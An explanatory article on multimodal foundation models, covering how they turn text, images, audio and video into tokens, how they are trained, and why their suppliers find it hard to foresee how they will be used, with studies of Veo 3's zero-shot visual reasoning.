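# Multimodal foundation models and the difficulty of foreseeing how they will be used

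## What is a multimodal foundation model, and what would it mean to foresee its uses?

A multimodal foundation model is a single artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes in several kinds of data, such as text, images, audio and video, and carries out many tasks on request. One person can photograph the display of a broken boiler and ask aloud what the error code means, while another uses the same model to summarise a contract. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's recent GPT models are examples. The companies that build these models have to decide before release which safeguards to add and which warnings to give, so they need some idea of how people will use them. Researchers have doubted for several years that anyone can foresee all of these uses.

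### The terms

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, defined by the data's form rather than its subject. For example, a photographed page of a contract reaches the model as an image, even though the writing is the part that matters.

The newer term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey written by more than 100 people at Stanford University. It refers to any model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training generally uses self-supervision, in which the model learns from exercises made from the data itself, without human labelling, such as guessing a hidden word in a sentence. Adaptation can mean further training on examples of a new task, or simply giving the model an instruction in plain language, called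 a prompt.

The Stanford group considered the term "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it left out what they thought was most important: that such a model is unfinished and serves as a base for others to build on. They found "language model" too narrow. They already saw models that combined language and images as a natural fit for fields like medicine, where a patient's record mixes scans, tables and notes.

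A foundation model is an unfinished product, and several organisations may work on it before it is used. The supplier (called the provider in European law) develops the model and makes it available to others. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the model in a product, a service or a workplace. Bommasani and colleagues described five stages (data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment) and pointed out that a different organisation may be responsible for each. If a hospital uses Gemini to build an assistant for its ward staff, the hospital is the deployer and Google is the supplier, which may know nothing about the ward.

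A deployment scenario specifies who uses the model, on what inputs, for what purpose and with what tools, and who else the use affects. A deployer usually knows its own scenario, but a supplier trying to foresee the model's uses would have to know every deployer's.

### Four things to foresee

The uses of a licence-plate reader, the camera system that lets cars in and out of a car park, are much easier to foresee. It has one input, a picture of the front or rear of a vehicle; one task, turning that picture into a string of letters and digits; and one setting, a post beside a lane. Its maker can list most of what could go wrong, such as mud on the plate, low sun, a foreign format, or an O that the software reads as a zero. For each of these, the maker can collect pictures, count the errors and publish a rate. The maker still can't foresee every use, since a log of plates also records who was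 where and when, and a car-park operator could pass it to someone who wants it for another purpose. But the secondary uses are few, and they all start from the same string of characters.

A model that accepts any mixture of text, images, audio and video is not tied to one setting, as a licence plate reader beside a road is. It may well read plates too, if somebody gives it a photograph of a car and asks. The plate reader's entire specified use is then just one of an unknown number of uses for the model, and quite possibly one that the supplier never wrote down.

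To foresee the uses of such a model, a supplier may try to foresee four different things: what the model can do, including capabilities that nobody intended or has yet noticed; what people will do with it; in what setting they will do it; and what harm could follow. The plate reader's design largely determines all four, but the supplier of a general model can foresee one without foreseeing the others.

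In *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026), Google opened orders for new glasses, due on 10 December, with a 12-megapixel camera through which Gemini gives the wearer translations, directions and other visual help. Suppose Google had complete knowledge of one capability, translating printed text in a photograph, down to the error rate for every language and typeface. A tourist might use it on a menu, a care worker on the label of a foreign medicine, and a visitor to an office on a letter lying on someone else's desk. The error rate is the same each time. A mistake on the menu would only spoil the tourist's dinner, unless the tourist has a nut allergy and eats something dangerous. A mistake on the label could lead to a wrong dose. With the letter, a correct translation causes the harm, so a more capable model makes it worse.

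Google listed an outward-facing indicator light, automatic redaction of faces and a physical power switch as protections for wearers and bystanders. So a supplier can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing each use that leads to it. But the designers shaped these protections around the harm they had in mind. Blurring faces helps passers-by but has no obvious benefit for the owner of the letter.

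Suppliers' documents tend to describe what a model can do but not who will use it, where, or whom the use will affect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a short document outlining the model's design and testing, recommends the model for applications that need "agentic performance" (carrying out a chain of actions), advanced coding, long or multimodal inputs, and algorithmic development. The list consists entirely of abilities and names no users, workplaces or people affected by the use. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summed up the intended uses of a newer Google model, somewhat mockingly, as "everything where more intelligence pays off". This breadth matters because much product regulation rests on the intended purpose, the use for which a supplier says a system is meant.

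### From the Stanford report to Gemini 4

Most of the well-known foundation models of 2021 handled only text. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented two much broader systems. Gato used a single network to hold conversations, caption pictures, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind had a list of Gato's tasks because it had trained the model on them, 604 in all. Flamingo took in text interleaved with images or video and replied in text. It could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, so what it could be used for depended on what users thought to show it. Today's models resemble Flamingo in this respect.

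OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that accepted images as well as text, and began offering image input to paying ChatGPT users that September. GPT-4o followed in May 2024. It used a single network to process the sound of a voice directly, whereas OpenAI's earlier voice feature had first turned speech into text.

Over the same years the models also reached more people. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) classed Flamingo as fully closed, meaning only its developer could use it, and GPT-4 as available to the public but only as a black box. It contrasted both with Meta's Llama 2, a text model whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) were widely available. A developer that is the only user of its model has little to foresee. If it offers the model to the public through its own service, it can still observe what passes through that service, but it cannot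 observe what people do with weights they download and run on their own machines.

Google chose to build Gemini as a "natively multimodal" model, which meant, as Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, explained, that images, video and other media went into the training data alongside text. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the version of November 2025 took in text, images, audio and video, up to about a million tokens at once, and returned only text. (A token is the unit in which a model processes data, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a slice of sound.)

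The Gemini 4 family began in October 2026 with Argon. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that Google gave it first to governments and trusted partners, with developers and the general public to follow. Three more models, Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen, came out in November. Argon and Carbon are for complex reasoning and long tasks. Hydrogen gives up some of that ability for speed and handles PDFs, spreadsheets, charts, audio files and recorded video, according to Kumari (2026) in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*. Neon sits between them, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* offers it to businesses as a way to combine all of those formats in a single million-token input. For output in other media, Google has a sister line, Gemini Omni, which generates and edits video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page advertises Omni with the slogan "Create anything from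 anything", which is so broad that it would be hard to list the intended uses.

By the end of November, Hydrogen was in use in Google Search worldwide, and Gemini could make phone calls and payments on a user's behalf in the United States. The deployment scenario includes tools like these as well as the inputs. Misreading a bill is a nuisance if the model only describes the bill, but it can lose the user money if the model also pays it.

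Suppliers also release new models in quick succession. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has sixteen entries in the Gemini series that the company published or updated between February and early November 2026, roughly one every two and a half weeks. A supplier therefore has little time to apply what it learns about how people use one model to the next.

### How regulators, researchers and suppliers put the problem

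In August 2024 four Australian regulators finished a working paper on multimodal foundation models. They wrote that the models' ability to turn one kind of data into another could open many opportunities for consumers and businesses across various industries. The regulators were the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the eSafety Commissioner and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which cooperate as the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG). They had a practical reason to write together, since a single deepfake, a fabricated but realistic image or recording of a person, can raise questions of online safety, privacy, misinformation and consumer protection, and none of the four is responsible for all of these.

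DP-REG defined a multimodal foundation model as one that can both process and output several types of data, and its summary focuses on outputs: scams, misinformation, and harmful content. The letter on the desk is a different kind of problem, because the model may return only a few lines of text and the trouble comes from the input. Adding modalities therefore expands both what a model can perceive and what it can make, and a supplier could be good at foreseeing the consequences of one and poor at the other.

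The regulators wrote that many of the risks resemble those they had already found in text-only language models, such as unexpected, inaccurate or harmful outputs, although multimodal models could amplify them.

Researchers had already explained why a foundation model's uses are hard to foresee, and their reasons hardly depend on images or sound. Bommasani and colleagues observed that it is easier to reason about a specific system for specific users than about a model that others could adapt to "any number of unforeseen downstream systems". They held that nobody can fully assess a foundation model's harms without knowing how someone will deploy it, and in their discussion of security they warned that generality raises the risk of "function creep", the drift of a technology into purposes for which nobody intended it. Their clearest example of a surprise was GPT-3, a text-only model with 175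 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Users could give GPT-3 a new task just by describing it in a prompt, an ability that OpenAI had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated.

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) compares foundation models to Swiss army knives and concludes that it is hard or even impossible to specify every use in advance. The comparison is about the number of functions, so it also applies to models that don't process images. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, expressed a similar view. He told Albergotti that Google tests a great deal, but that nothing can replace "hundreds of millions of users testing something in many different ways". By his account, suppliers can't learn everything they would like to know about a model until after they release it.

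"Every single use" is a severe standard, though, and a supplier may not need to meet it. Bommasani and colleagues suggested testing the model on a representative set of likely tasks and publishing the results, much as makers of metals and plastics publish data sheets. A steelmaker does not know which bridge its beams will end up in. The analogy is good as long as somebody knows which properties matter. Engineers have long agreed on those for steel, but a data sheet for the camera glasses could report translation accuracy very precisely and still not help anyone foresee the case of the office visitor.

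Imagining the glasses without a camera is a rough way to separate two sources of the supplier's difficulty, the added input types and a generality that text-only models share. The care worker could still type out the words on the medicine label, and a wrong translation could still lead to a wrong dose in a care home the supplier has never heard of, so that part of the difficulty doesn't depend on images. The office visitor would have to stand at a stranger's desk and copy out a letter by hand, and would probably not bother. If most of the difficulty is like the care worker's case, restricting or separately testing each input type will not remove much of it. If the office visitor's case is more typical, it might.

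## How does one model take in text, images, audio and video?

A multimodal model converts each input, such as a paragraph of text, a photograph or a voice message, into a sequence of vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. A single network then processes the whole sequence. If the conversion discards some information, such as tone of voice, the model's supplier can rule out uses that depend on it. But users may find purposes for the remaining information that the supplier never considered.

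### Turning each input into vectors

Text is the simplest case. A program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. A Gemini token is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Google. Gemma 4, Google's family of smaller open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters), has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The model stores one vector for each entry, so it only has to look up each token's vector in a table. In Gemma 4 12B, which has about 12 billion parameters, each vector is 3,840 numbers long.

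Images have no such vocabulary, so the usual method is to cut them into small squares called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a matrix of learned numbers to get a vector of the required length. It also adds numbers that encode the patch's row and column, because otherwise the network could not distinguish a photograph from the same patches in a different order. The model then treats each of the 196 vectors as one token.

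For video, the software picks out still frames at intervals and treats each one as an image. Google samples one frame per second by default. At 196 tokens per frame, a minute of video takes 11,760 tokens, not counting the sound. The model doesn't receive anything that happens entirely between two frames, so it could miss a car that crosses the picture in half a second.

A digital sound recording is a list of measurements, 16,000 per second in Gemma 4's case. The software cuts the list into 40-millisecond slices of 640 measurements each. Gemma 4 12B multiplies each slice by a matrix, much as it does with image patches. The smaller Gemma models first run the sound through a separate network, then pass that network's vectors to the language model.

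Other models represent sound as codec tokens. A codec is a compression program, and a neural codec learns from recordings how to replace each slice of sound with the closest entries in a fixed list. A model can then speak by predicting one entry after another, as it predicts text tokens when it writes. The French laboratory Kyutai built its conversational model Moshi this way. The codec loses any detail in the sound that the entries don't capture.

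### How much fits into a current model

The context window is the number of tokens a model can handle at once. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reported from the model card that Gemini 4 Neon's window is a million tokens, including output. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers, gives approximate token rates for images, sound and video that apply to all Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. The last column of the table divides a million tokens by each rate.

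| Input | Default rate | Amount that fills a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 token per 4 characters or so | 600,000 to 800,000 English words |
| Still images | 1,120 tokens per image | about 890 images |
| Sound | 25 tokens per second | about 11 hours |
| Video with sound | 70 tokens per frame, plus the sound | just under 3 hours |

At these rates, a minute of video takes 4,200 tokens for the frames and 1,500 for the sound. Each frame gets a sixteenth of the tokens of a still photograph, which is enough to follow what people are doing but often too few to read a page that somebody holds up. For video with a lot of text, Google recommends a higher setting of 280 tokens per frame. An hour-long lecture then takes about 1.08 million tokens and no longer fits in the context window. Several of the Gemini 3 models can avoid this by loading only the parts of a video needed to answer the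 user's question, which Google estimates could reduce the lecture to about 108,000 tokens. The question then determines which parts of the video the model processes.

Developers who build on the model can change the rates, which affects what it can be used for. With Gemma 4, Google DeepMind offers budgets of 70 to 1,120 tokens per image and recommends the higher ones for small print. In the 12B model, each token covers a patch of 48 by 48 pixels, so 70 tokens cover an image of roughly 400 by 400 pixels and 1,120 tokens cover one of roughly 1,600 by 1,600. If a photograph of an office shows a letter on a desk, the letter would probably be unreadable at the lowest budget but might be readable at the highest. A deployer that raises the budget so that its app can read receipts may also make the letter readable, and the supplier has no part in that decision.

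Some limits are firmer, such as Gemma 4's maximum of 30 seconds of audio, or 60 seconds of video at one frame per second. A deployer can still process a whole meeting by cutting the recording into pieces and feeding them in one by one.

### How the network combines the tokens

Once everything is a vector, the network combines the vectors by self-attention, a calculation in which each token draws information from the others. For each token i, the network computes three new vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A high total means that token j is relevant to token i. The network turns the totals into weights that add up to one:

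w(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σₘ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token m that token i may draw on. The network then adds up the values of these tokens, each multiplied by its weight, and uses the result to update the vector of token i. Gemma 4 12B does this in each of its 48 layers.

If someone photographs a boiler and asks what the error code means, the model can give a high weight to the image patches that show the display when it updates the vector for the token "code". That vector then includes information about the digits on the display. The same formula applies whether a vector came from part of a word, an image or a sound. A developer who can turn a new kind of data into vectors can therefore add it without redesigning the network, although the network still has to learn what the new vectors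 mean.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. The 11,760 tokens in the minute of video make about 138 million pairs, so developers limit which tokens the network compares. In Gemma 4 12B, five out of every six layers compare each token with only the nearest 1,024 tokens, and the sixth covers the whole sequence. A language model also generally processes each token using information only from earlier tokens, so a recording that comes after an image can't affect how the model processes the image.

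### Separate encoders, early fusion and no encoders

Most developers of multimodal models start with a language model and add an encoder, a network already trained to turn images or sound into informative vectors. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach. The encoder's vectors aren't in the format the language model takes as input, so the developer has to connect the two. LLaVA, an open research model from 2023, uses a projection to convert each image vector into the format of a word vector, then places it in the sequence alongside the words. Flamingo keeps the image vectors out of the sequence and adds layers to its language model that let the text tokens draw on the image through cross-attention. This works like self-attention, except that the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the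 image.

The main advantage of this design is that both networks already exist, so the developer may need to train little more than the connection between them. The encoder can also be quite small. In the largest Gemma 4 model, it has 550 million parameters, compared with about 30 billion for the language model. But Google DeepMind kept the encoder frozen during pretraining, so the rest of the model had to work with whatever the encoder passed on. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* adds that separate encoders slow the model down and take up memory.

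In early fusion, one network learns from all the modalities together from the start. Meta's Chameleon (2024) represented images with tokens from a fixed list, much as an audio codec does with sounds, and trained a single network on sequences that mixed these tokens with text. Such a model can produce images as well as take them in, because it does both by predicting the next token. However, the developer has to pay for a full training run instead of building on a finished language model, and replacing each part of an image with the closest token on the list loses some fine detail.

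Google's natively multimodal Gemini models also learned from all the modalities together, but this didn't rule out encoders. According to Google DeepMind, the first ones, from 2023, took in sound as features from a separate speech model, and Harwath and colleagues list Gemini among the systems with parallel encoders for images and sound.

Gemini Ultra, the largest of those first models, beat the previous best results on all nine image, six video and five speech benchmarks that Google DeepMind reported. This shows that one very large model can do well in all three areas, despite the worry that a jointly trained network might do every job worse than a specialist. It is harder to say how much the joint training contributed, because Google compared Gemini with other companies' models and its own older ones, which differed in many other ways.

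Gemma 4 12B, unlike the other members of its family, has no separate encoders. A single matrix multiplication replaces the image encoder, and another feeds raw slices of sound directly into the language model. Because no part of the model is frozen, a developer can adapt all of it to a new task in one pass.

Harwath and colleagues suspected that such a model would have to develop encoders of its own. They tested it on 1,142 questions meant to be answerable only by combining an image with a recording. The network can normally start combining the two in its first layer, but the researchers ran the text, image and sound through the early layers separately and merged them only at a chosen layer. When they merged them by about layer 12, the model got around 40% of the answers right, the same as usual. When they merged them later, accuracy fell towards 25%, the level of guessing. Google DeepMind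 therefore appears to have trained the first quarter of the network to do much the same job as encoders it already had.

A model without an audio encoder may also be worse at recognising speech. On FLEURS, a multilingual transcription test, Google DeepMind reported an error rate of 6.9% for the 12B model, which has no audio encoder, and 8% for the smaller E4B, which has one (the 12B figure leaves out Chinese). In an outside test cited by Harwath and colleagues, the 12B model had a word error rate of 23.9% on GigaSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, podcasts and online videos, compared with 11.1% for the E4B. A deployer who used the FLEURS figures to choose a model for transcribing podcasts may well have picked the wrong one.

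### The stages of training

Training begins with a network whose parameters are more or less random. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of data and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Gemma 4's data included web documents in more than 140 languages, code, images and, for the models that accept it, audio. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance which tasks the model should learn.

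Developers include paired data, such as photographs with captions and recordings with transcripts, because without it the model would not learn how image vectors relate to text vectors. For example, a model can better predict the caption "a dog on a beach" from the image patches that precede it if it links certain patterns of pixels with the word "dog". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes audio and video training data with text captions.

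In a design with a separate encoder, aligning the modalities can be its own training stage. LLaVA's developers first trained only the projection, on images with captions, and kept the encoder and language model unchanged. In a jointly trained model, image-caption pairs are mixed in with the other training data. In both cases, the captions mention places, brands, illnesses and many other things that no developer has reviewed individually, so the model can acquire abilities that nobody anticipated.

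A pretrained model continues a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which means training the model on example requests with good answers. Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 3 Pro with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and with data showing which answers people preferred. For Gemma 4, the company removed examples with unsafe answers or certain personal information from the tuning data, and included examples that encourage the model to hedge or refuse when it might otherwise make something up.

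A supplier's expectations about use enter the model mainly at this stage, because someone has to choose the example requests. A supplier that expects people to photograph strangers and ask who they are can train the model to decline. If the supplier hasn't thought of a request, the model will decline it only if it happens to generalise from a similar one. Training the model to decline also doesn't usually remove the underlying ability, which came from pretraining.

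### A chain of models or one end-to-end model

A voice assistant can be a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's voice feature worked like this before GPT-4o. In an end-to-end model, one network processes the audio directly and may also produce the spoken reply.

A model with a separate audio encoder isn't a chain if its language model receives vectors, which can carry the tone of a voice along with the words, rather than the words alone. Suppose a caller says "I'm fine" in a trembling voice while somebody shouts in the background. The transcript reads "I'm fine", just as it would if the caller were calm and alone, had a different accent or were a different person. In a chain, the language model therefore has no access to tone, accent, speaker identity or background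 sound, unless the supplier adds a program that describes them.

Google DeepMind said it fed sound directly into the first Gemini models partly so that they could capture nuances that a transcript usually loses. There are also practical reasons to avoid a chain of separate programs. Each program has to wait for at least some output from the one before it, and the speech recogniser's mistakes carry over into the answer. Delay matters a great deal in conversation. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, from December 2026, advertises a wait of 0.39 seconds before the first sound of a reply, down from more than a second in the previous version.

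In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) measured what information about a voice Gemma 4 12B retains internally. They played it 4,620 recordings of people reading sentences aloud. At each layer, they trained a probe, a very simple classifier that tries to predict a property of the recording from the model's internal vectors alone. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the vectors must contain that information in an accessible form.

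The probes recovered pitch almost perfectly by layer 4. At layer 6, they identified the right speaker from the hundreds in the collection 99.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Their accuracy at identifying speakers then fell to chance by the last layer, but they could recover the speaker's recorded gender almost perfectly throughout. The region a speaker's accent came from was much harder to recover, though the probes still did better than chance. In a separate test, Harwath and colleagues used the first 12 layers of the same model to classify the emotion in a voice with 67% accuracy, about as good as the best dedicated speech encoder in their comparison.

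These results are for one model. Rahul and colleagues used clean recordings, so their work doesn't show the effect of background noise, and their speaker test covered only voices that the probe had already been trained on. They also point out that a probe can find information that the model never uses in its answers. This is a problem for a supplier, which can't tell from the probe whether the model's information about a speaker's gender affects the advice that speaker gets.

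The supplier of a chain knows without testing that its language model won't treat two callers with identical transcripts differently because of how they sound. It can also read the transcripts to see exactly what the language model received. The supplier of an end-to-end model has to test for each way a speaker's voice might affect the model's behavior, as OpenAI did when it checked whether GPT-4o would identify people by their voices, and it can only test for effects it has thought of.

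The guarantee is limited because transcripts are often not identical. Speech recognisers tend to make more mistakes with some accents than with others, so a speaker's accent can still affect the answer. The words can also reveal a lot about the speaker even without her voice, as when a caller mentions a husband, a parish and a bad hip.

The same reasoning applies to images. A supplier could put a text reader in front of a language model so that only the words in a photograph get through. The model would then receive no information about faces, rooms or the condition of the people in them, so the supplier could rule out many uses. But someone could still use the camera glasses to read a letter on another person's desk, because that requires only the words.

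## Why does each added input type open up so many new uses?

A new input type opens up many uses because the supplier doesn't have to build them one by one. Users can set a task by describing it and can mix several kinds of data in a single request, and the model can apply what it learned from one kind of data to another. Cameras and microphones also capture a lot that nobody chose to send, which is rare with text.

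### Where the new uses come from

If the maker of the licence-plate reader wanted it to read parcel labels as well, the company would have to collect pictures of labels, pay people to mark the right answers, retrain the software and test it. With a foundation model, a user can ask for the same task by typing or speaking a sentence. Researchers call this zero-shot use, which means the model performs a task from an instruction, without training or examples for that task.

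GPT-3 made this practical for text, although its users often had to supply worked examples in the right format. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes the change with GPT-3.5 as a move from showing the model a pattern to telling an assistant what you want. Once a model that follows instructions also accepts images, any instruction that makes sense for a picture becomes a possible task. "Is this mushroom edible?", "Which of these wires is live?" and "Is this signature genuine?" are equally easy to ask, though the model may answer them badly.

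The model can also apply knowledge across modalities. A photograph of a boiler's display shows an error code but not its meaning, which the model may have learned from the text of manuals and repair forums. Image input therefore lets people apply much of the model's written knowledge to anything they can photograph. The transfer can also go the other way. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Omni draws on Gemini's knowledge of the world when it generates video, so a user could ask for a clip of a working heart valve without describing the anatomy.

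Finally, one type of input can supply information that another lacks. Android Authority's *Gemini Live is becoming a more helpful digital assistant that responds naturally* (2025) retells a story from a Google product manager who was abroad and couldn't work out whether he was allowed to park. He pointed his phone's camera at the street and asked. Gemini looked up the local rules, translated the signs and highlighted a spot where he could park free for two hours. The model needed both inputs, because the question conveyed what he wanted and the picture showed where he was. The story comes from a company briefing, so it illustrates what combining inputs makes possible, but not how often it works.

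### Counting the combinations

Each input type is either present in or absent from a request to a multimodal model, and at least one must be present. With n types, there are therefore 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations.

| Input types the model accepts | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Text | 1 |
| Text and images | 3 |
| Text, images and audio | 7 |
| Text, images, audio and video | 15 |

Four input types can be used in 15 combinations, counting four single types, six pairs, four groups of three, and all four together. Each added type doubles the number of combinations and adds one, because the new type can be added to any existing combination or be used alone.

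Adding output types multiplies the number of possible combinations. According to Afridi and colleagues, OpenAI presented GPT-4o as taking any combination of text, audio, images and video and producing text, audio and images. Four input types make 15 combinations and three output types make seven, so there are 15 × 7 = 105 pairings of input and output, compared with one for a model that only turns text into text. If a deployer can also switch each of five tools on or off, such as web search or payments, there are 2⁵ = 32 sets of tools and 105 × 32 = 3,360 possibilities. Ten settings, from a kitchen to a hospital ward, would bring the total to 33,600.

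The five tools and ten settings are arbitrary, so the total is not an estimate of how many uses there are. The 15 is the maximum number of combinations of input formats that a supplier has to consider, and a real product may support fewer. Google advertised Omni as able to create from any input, but 9to5Google (2026) reported that its audio input was at first limited to speech samples. Some combinations hardly differ, since a video already contains pictures and usually sound, and others may have almost no users.

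The count also doesn't show the variety of uses within each combination. Text alone counts as one combination, yet it covers contracts, love letters and computer code. The tourist's menu and the letter on a stranger's desk both involve a picture and a request to translate it, so a supplier could test all 15 combinations and still miss the difference between them.

### A video generator that solves mazes

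Google built Veo 3, released in 2025, to generate short videos from a written description and an optional opening picture. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether it could also do visual jobs for which engineers normally build separate programs. They analysed 18,384 generated videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged qualitatively and seven that they measured. Google had not explicitly trained the model for these tasks, except for removing visual noise, which is close to how such models learn to make video.

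The researchers turned each task into a request for an eight-second video that would show the answer, with a picture they supplied as the first frame. To find the edges in a photograph, they asked for the edges to become black outlines while the objects faded away. To solve a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green circle.

For the 62 qualitative tasks, the researchers ran each prompt 12 times and judged whether each video solved the task. They took any success as a sign that Veo 3 had the ability, and a success rate close to 100% as a sign that the ability was reliable. Veo 3 sharpened blurred pictures, simulated objects floating or sinking, turned a selfie into a professional portrait and showed hands rolling a burrito. It couldn't show how to fold laundry or plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

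The seven measured tasks give a more exact picture.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges | 0.77 out of 1, best of ten attempts | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Marking out separate objects | 0.74 out of 1, best of ten attempts | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor; a specialised model did better |
| Lining up every animal in a picture | up to 93% within ten attempts | Veo 2 was near chance |
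| Editing a picture | kept fine detail, but tended to animate the scene | Veo 2 did worse |
| Solving 5 by 5 mazes | 78% within ten attempts | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing a symmetrical pattern | far ahead of both comparison models | Veo 2 and Nano Banana |
| Completing a visual analogy | could do changes of colour and size; below chance on reflection and rotation | Veo 2 struggled with all four |

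Veo 3 came out about half a year after Veo 2. Anyone who had tested Veo 2 on mazes would have had good reason not to expect Veo 3 to solve them.

However, success within ten attempts is a generous standard. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a one-in-seven chance of success on each attempt would be enough to reach 78% over ten. A person who can see which path is right can discard the failures, but a deployer who wants a machine to rely on the answer needs another way to identify it. For marking out objects, the researchers also scored the best frame in each video, and a user would not know in advance which frame that was.

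The wording of the request also made a large difference. Veo 3 separated objects from a green background better than from a white one (0.74 against 0.66), possibly because it had learned from so much green-screen footage. On symmetrical patterns, the best prompt scored 40 percentage points higher than the worst for recognisable shapes and 64 points higher for random ones. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore regard their scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. When a model fails a supplier's test, the reason may be only that the tester worded the request badly.

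It is also unclear which model solved some of the tasks. The researchers used Veo through a Google service in which a language model rewrites each prompt before it goes to the video generator. They thought the language model had probably solved some tasks, such as the Sudokus, and treated the two models as a single system. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetrical patterns or a robot-navigation task from the picture. For the other tasks, the study's results don't show how much each model contributed. This matters much more for the theory that video models are learning to reason than for a supplier, whose customers get both models together.

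### Later tests of the same ability

In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 and its competitors a stricter test, MME-CoF, with 59 tasks in 12 categories, including geometry, counting, medical images and computer screens. Each model made six videos per task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked them from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Of the six models, OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72. The two versions of Veo 3 averaged 1.44 and 1.45, and Kling v1 averaged 0.64. The videos tended to look steady but show something other than what the researchers had asked for. Marks for a stable picture ranged from 1.88 to 2.43, but no model scored above 0.59 for following the instructions.

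In their closer study, Guo and colleagues found that Veo 3 did best when the target was large and distinct and the path was short. On long, branching routes, it took wrong turns. When they asked it to zoom in on medical scans, it distorted the organs. When they asked it to click on something in a screenshot, it missed the right spot and sometimes altered icons or added new ones.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether Veo 3 could ever do a task, so one success in 12 attempts was enough. Guo and colleagues averaged over all attempts, which is closer to what a deployer would experience. Their benchmark has only about five tasks per category, and the marks varied widely, which makes the ranking of the leading models uncertain but less easily explains why all the models scored low.

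Researchers have since built larger tests, such as *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which has 27 tasks in 810 versions. It uses realistic pictures because He and colleagues found that models broke down more often on line drawings. The score multiplies how far a video gets towards the goal by how well it follows the rules, so a model gains little from reaching a maze's exit through a wall. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. He and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model could solve in a trial and at least one could not, so these scores reflect performance at the edge of current ability rather than on an average request.

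The visual quality of a generated video is a poor indicator of whether its content is correct. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for the visual quality of its videos but 1.6% for reaching the correct result.

Researchers also disagree about how the models reach an answer when they succeed. Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that a video model works through a problem frame by frame, as a language model can work through one in writing. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) disputes this. It examined diffusion models, which start with random noise and clean it up over many steps, and found that the solution forms mainly over those steps rather than from one frame to the next. Work by He and colleagues found that the later steps mostly refine an early guess and seldom correct a wrong one. If this is right, the video of the red circle moving through the maze shows a finished answer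 and isn't a record of how the model reached it.

### Screenshots and ordinary software

Most computer programs are designed for a person using a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. A text-only model can operate such a program only if the program has an interface for other software, or if something turns the contents of the screen into text. A model that reads images can work from a screenshot. Control software sends it a picture of the screen along with the task. The model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The control software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, and this repeats until the task is done or the model stops without finishing it.

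Image input could in principle let a model do anything that people do with ordinary software, from running a payroll to booking a doctor's appointment. The model's supplier didn't build the payroll program, and the company that did may never have expected a model to use it.

On short tasks, the leading models are now better at this than people. The tracking site gentic.news lists Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, at 82.8% on a checked version of OSWorld, a set of tasks in real operating systems, where human experts scored 72.4%. The successor test is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The test divides each task into checkpoints, so scorers can give an agent (a model that carries out a chain of actions) credit for completing part of a task or only for finishing all of it.

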